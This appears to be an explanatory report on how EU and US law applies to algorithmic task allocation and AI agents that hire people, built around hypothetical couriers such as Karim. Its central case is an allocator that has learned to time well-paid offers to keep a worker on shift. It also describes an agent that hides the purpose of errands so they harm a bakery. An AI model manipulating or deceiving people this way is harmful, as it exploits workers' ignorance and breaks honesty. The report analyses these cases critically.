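Platforms must tell workers, including self-employed people, which automated systems help to decide their assignments and pay. They must list the main factors and their relative importance, and explain how a worker's own behaviour influences the decisions. Workers get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask.

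An honest explanation would mention the earnings page. But a platform could write "recent activity in the app" and say it had complied. Karim could ask for more detail, though he would have to suspect something first. Employees' representatives are better placed to find out, because they receive the detailed version automatically and can bring in an expert. The platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

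Karim can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. He knows about the €15 job but not the jobs that went to other people. But the directive's preamble extends this right to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", so he would have a reasonable argument for asking why he got nothing good between six and ten.

The directive forbids platforms from processing data about a person's emotional or psychological state, or inferring that state from other data. Karim's lawyer could argue that being about to give up for the night is a psychological state. The platform would reply that it only records which pages he opens. If the ban covered every guess about what a courier will do next, a platform couldn't estimate who would accept an order, so a court might well prefer a narrower reading. The ban would apply much more clearly to an allocator that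 inferred from Karim's typing that he was frustrated.

The rule on human decisions is also harder to apply than it looks. A human being must take any decision to restrict someone's account, and the preamble counts limits on access to work assignments as a restriction. Read literally, this would require a person to decide that Karim shouldn't get the good orders. It would also require a person to approve every delivery, because any order given to one courier is unavailable to the others. The rule makes more sense for lasting or punitive limits. For example, EUobserver's *EU gig-workers still exploited, despite landmark laws* cites a labour law professor who said that couriers in Spain who organised with a workers' group could suddenly stop receiving deliveries.

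The ban on "undue pressure" seems to fit Karim best, though it protects only employees. The preamble warns about systems that shorten the gaps between jobs and extend work beyond normal hours. To use the ban, Karim would first have to show that he is an employee. The directive helps him by presuming employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must then prove otherwise. Evidence of how the allocator steers him might support his claim.

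Karim would then have to show that the allocator put pressure on him, and a welcome job offer doesn't feel like pressure. A rule against pressure works better for coercion than for manipulation, because people notice coercion but usually don't notice manipulation. His best argument would be about how the pattern of offers had affected his hours over several months.

### Four countries on time

A directive tells governments what their laws must achieve, and a worker generally can't use it against a private company until the country has put it into national law. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to do so, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria,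 Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Karim could therefore expect the new rights in Milan but not yet in Berlin, where he would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which already lets people contest some fully automated decisions. The European Commission can take late governments to court. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistleblowers.

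Passing a law late may be better than passing a bad one. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute says there is a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to weaken protections for other workers. The directive forbids governments to use it to justify lowering existing protection.

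### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act covers warehouses as well as platforms. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, Article 5 has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

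The word "purposefully" doesn't excuse an allocator that found its method by trial and error, according to the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Under the guidelines, a system can break the ban without any human intending it to manipulate, and they cite Carroll and colleagues on how systems can learn manipulation from their training data. They make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. Karim's allocator repeats its trick because the trick works, so its manipulation would be hard to call incidental.

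The European Commission's guidelines give a very similar example of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Karim's allocator also uses something it has secretly learned about him to choose when to act.

Material distortion would probably not be the main obstacle. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires some understanding of how the system may affect one's behaviour. Karim doesn't have that understanding, and he stays an hour he would otherwise have spent at home. The platform would answer that he saw the pay and accepted the job freely.

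Significant harm is much harder to show. Over 240 working days Karim loses 240 hours, worth €3,600 at his old rate. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how it accumulates, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. A year of late evenings across thousands of couriers might qualify, though a single late evening clearly would not. Authorities have to judge each case separately, so nobody can say exactly where the threshold is.

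This threshold covers manipulation that seriously harms a few people better than manipulation that takes a little from many. RaCaS steered people very effectively, but they lost only about three cents each. An allocator that took ten minutes a day from each worker could make its owner a lot of money and still be legal.

A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which under the guidelines can include heavy debt or migration status. It might apply if the allocator kept Karim waiting longest because he was in debt. This ban doesn't require proof that the system impaired his ability to make an informed decision, but it still requires significant harm.

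### High-risk systems, from December 2027

The AI Act also allows some systems but treats them as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that these include systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, traits or characteristics. Karim's allocator qualifies because it acts on his habit of checking his earnings, and so would one that gave Ines short jobs at 5:55 because she tends to finish them. An allocator that sent every order to the nearest courier probably wouldn't qualify.

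The Commission's draft guidelines on this category, published in May 2026, give examples of tools that allocate work, determine pay or monitor behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Putting a manager like Marta between the software and the workers wouldn't by itself take a system out of the category. The draft isn't binding and has no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

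Companies that supply or use high-risk systems will have duties on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. None of these duties directly forbids what happened to Karim. But the supplier would have to assess the system's risks, so a regulator could compare that assessment with what the system did. A company that had never considered whether its allocator kept people at work would have to explain why.

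These duties were to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Karim has little protection under the Act except the ban, which has a high threshold for harm.

### American rules on earnings claims and dismissal

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive gig workers about pay. In October 2024 it announced that Lyft would pay $2.1 million to settle a complaint about its advertisements to drivers. According to the FTC, the hourly earnings that Lyft advertised came from the best-paid fifth of drivers and overstated what most drivers made by as much as 30%. Lyft had also promoted guaranteed earnings for completing a set number of rides without making clear that it would pay only the difference between the guaranteed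 amount and what a driver earned. Some drivers thought the guarantee was a bonus on top of their fares.

That case concerned what Lyft told drivers about their pay, whereas Karim's platform misleads him through the timing of true offers. If the platform claimed that his offers depended only on distance and demand, the claim would be false and the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case. If the platform said nothing, the FTC could argue that failing to disclose the reason for the timing was deceptive. It could also argue that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Karim can't easily avoid a practice he doesn't know about. The Lyft settlement didn't test either argument.

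California came close to regulating assignments directly in September 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. The table compares the two bills, using that article, the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* and Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

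| | SB 7 (2025) | SB 947 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Discipline and dismissal |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Not covered |
| Notice to workers | Usually before the employer uses the system | After a decision that relied primarily on it |
| Status | Vetoed | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

SB 947 won't help Karim, because he is a contractor and nobody has disciplined him. The law might not help an employee in his position either. Unless a court treated the lost jobs as discipline, an employer could stop sending someone work without the human check that the law requires for dismissal. The law also doesn't define when an employer "primarily relies" on software, so employers and workers will probably fight over that in court.

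Newsom signed two related bills. From 1 January 2027, AB 1883 will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotional states, with an exception for safety. Like the European ban on psychological data, it may not cover an allocator that only predicts when someone will leave. SB 951 requires more detail in notices of layoffs caused by automation and does not address task assignment.

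### When an AI agent does the hiring

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a worker can't sue it for unpaid wages. The worker has to sue the person or company behind it, but on RentAHuman the worker often can't tell who that is.

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider that supplies a system and the deployer that uses it. The bakery chain that had an agent split its plan into four harmless errands would be a deployer. Someone who used an agent for a purely personal errand would not have a deployer's duties, but the provider would still have its own. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against manipulation they could reasonably foresee and to exclude banned uses in their contracts.

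Article 5 also counts harm to people other than the person the system manipulates. That could matter in the bakery case, because the baker, who loses a livelihood, is harmed more than Ines, who loses a place to buy bread. A court would still have to find that leaving out the purpose was a deceptive technique and that it led to the closure. The chain could reply that it could have sent its own staff to photograph the prices and that competing with a small bakery is legal.

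Providers must also design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. This rule would cover Luna's job interviews if they took place in Europe. But someone who learns that an AI is hiring them still doesn't know who owns it or what the job is for.

The Platform Work Directive applies to work done in the European Union, wherever the platform is based. It could cover the person who walked in circles in Porto, provided RentAHuman organises the work and doesn't merely advertise it. But the directive's duties fall on the platform and companies that process data on its behalf, whereas an agent on RentAHuman acts for a client. The site could fully explain its own search and payment systems and still be unable to tell workers why an agent chose them.

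The site is still the easiest party to hold responsible, because it handles the payment and is easy to find. The directive already requires governments to consider shared liability when a platform uses subcontractors. A similar rule for agent marketplaces could make the site liable whenever it couldn't name the client, which would give it a strong reason to check who was paying.

### What employers and unions want

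Business groups in California objected most strongly to SB 7's reach. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce argued that treating contractors like employees would make it harder and more expensive for small businesses to hire them. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom complained the bill required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its limits on customer ratings could stop companies from using software to reward their best workers.

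In Europe, lawyers who represent employers worry about uncertainty because the directive leaves the criteria for employment largely to each country. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* warns that the directive could lead to many claims from people who say a company wrongly classed them as self-employed.

Another reason for platforms to resist explaining their allocators is that workers could take advantage of the explanation. Manne made a similar argument for hiding destinations from Uber drivers. This reasoning has some force when the software detects fraud, but in Karim's case it mostly counts against the allocator, because the method works only while he doesn't understand it.

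Unions answer that workers can't defend themselves against systems they can't see. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that AI is subjecting more and more workers to intrusive management by algorithm, and that governments that miss the deadline are denying millions of people basic rights. More than 40% of platform workers in a recent European survey reported intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features in their work, according to Europinione. Some of the workers Human Rights Watch interviewed around the world said bonuses, ratings and other pressures from algorithms had pushed them to accept unsafe orders.

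Spain's experience supports the unions' wish for strong enforcement. Its 2021 Rider Law made food couriers employees and set rules for algorithms. Just Eat employed its couriers directly and signed an agreement with unions. Glovo, the largest company, kept using self-employed couriers for years, and the authorities said in 2025 that they were demanding €450 million from it. Glovo's parent company told EUobserver that Glovo had always followed the law. Employers also have a reason to want strong enforcement, since weak enforcement leaves companies that comply at a disadvantage.

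The objection about innocuous tools is a good reason to limit notices, because workers who get one for every spreadsheet will stop reading them, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out assignments altogether. A law could require notices only for systems that use a worker's own behaviour or traits to decide what they are offered. The AI Act's high-risk list is limited in much the same way. Karim's employer would then have to tell him about the allocator that tracks when he checks his earnings, but not about the route planner.

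### Whether telling workers would be enough

Specific disclosure would protect Karim. If the €15 offer included the words "we send better jobs to couriers who seem about to stop", he and every other courier would open the earnings page all evening. The allocator could no longer tell from page visits who was leaving, so the platform would have little reason to keep using them. A sentence about "recent activity" in a document he read on his first day would give him almost no protection.

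But a platform can't disclose an effect it doesn't know about. Its engineers could accurately report how much weight the allocator gave to page views without realising that the system was keeping people at work.

Someone would have to test the system from outside. Karim could open the earnings page at 50 randomly chosen moments and note the next offer each time. If one offer in five is normally well paid, he should see about ten of those. The chance of seeing 20 or more by luck is about one in a thousand. A regulator could run the same test on hundreds of accounts, even if the platform didn't understand its own software.

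Disclosure would help much less with some other kinds of influence. It didn't protect the debaters, and warnings only partly protected students from an AI's mistakes. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that people may be unable to resist some techniques they know about, and that labelling a chatbot or a fake video may not stop it from misleading them. A worker who has to write arguments for a later shift would benefit more from the right to refuse the job than from a notice.
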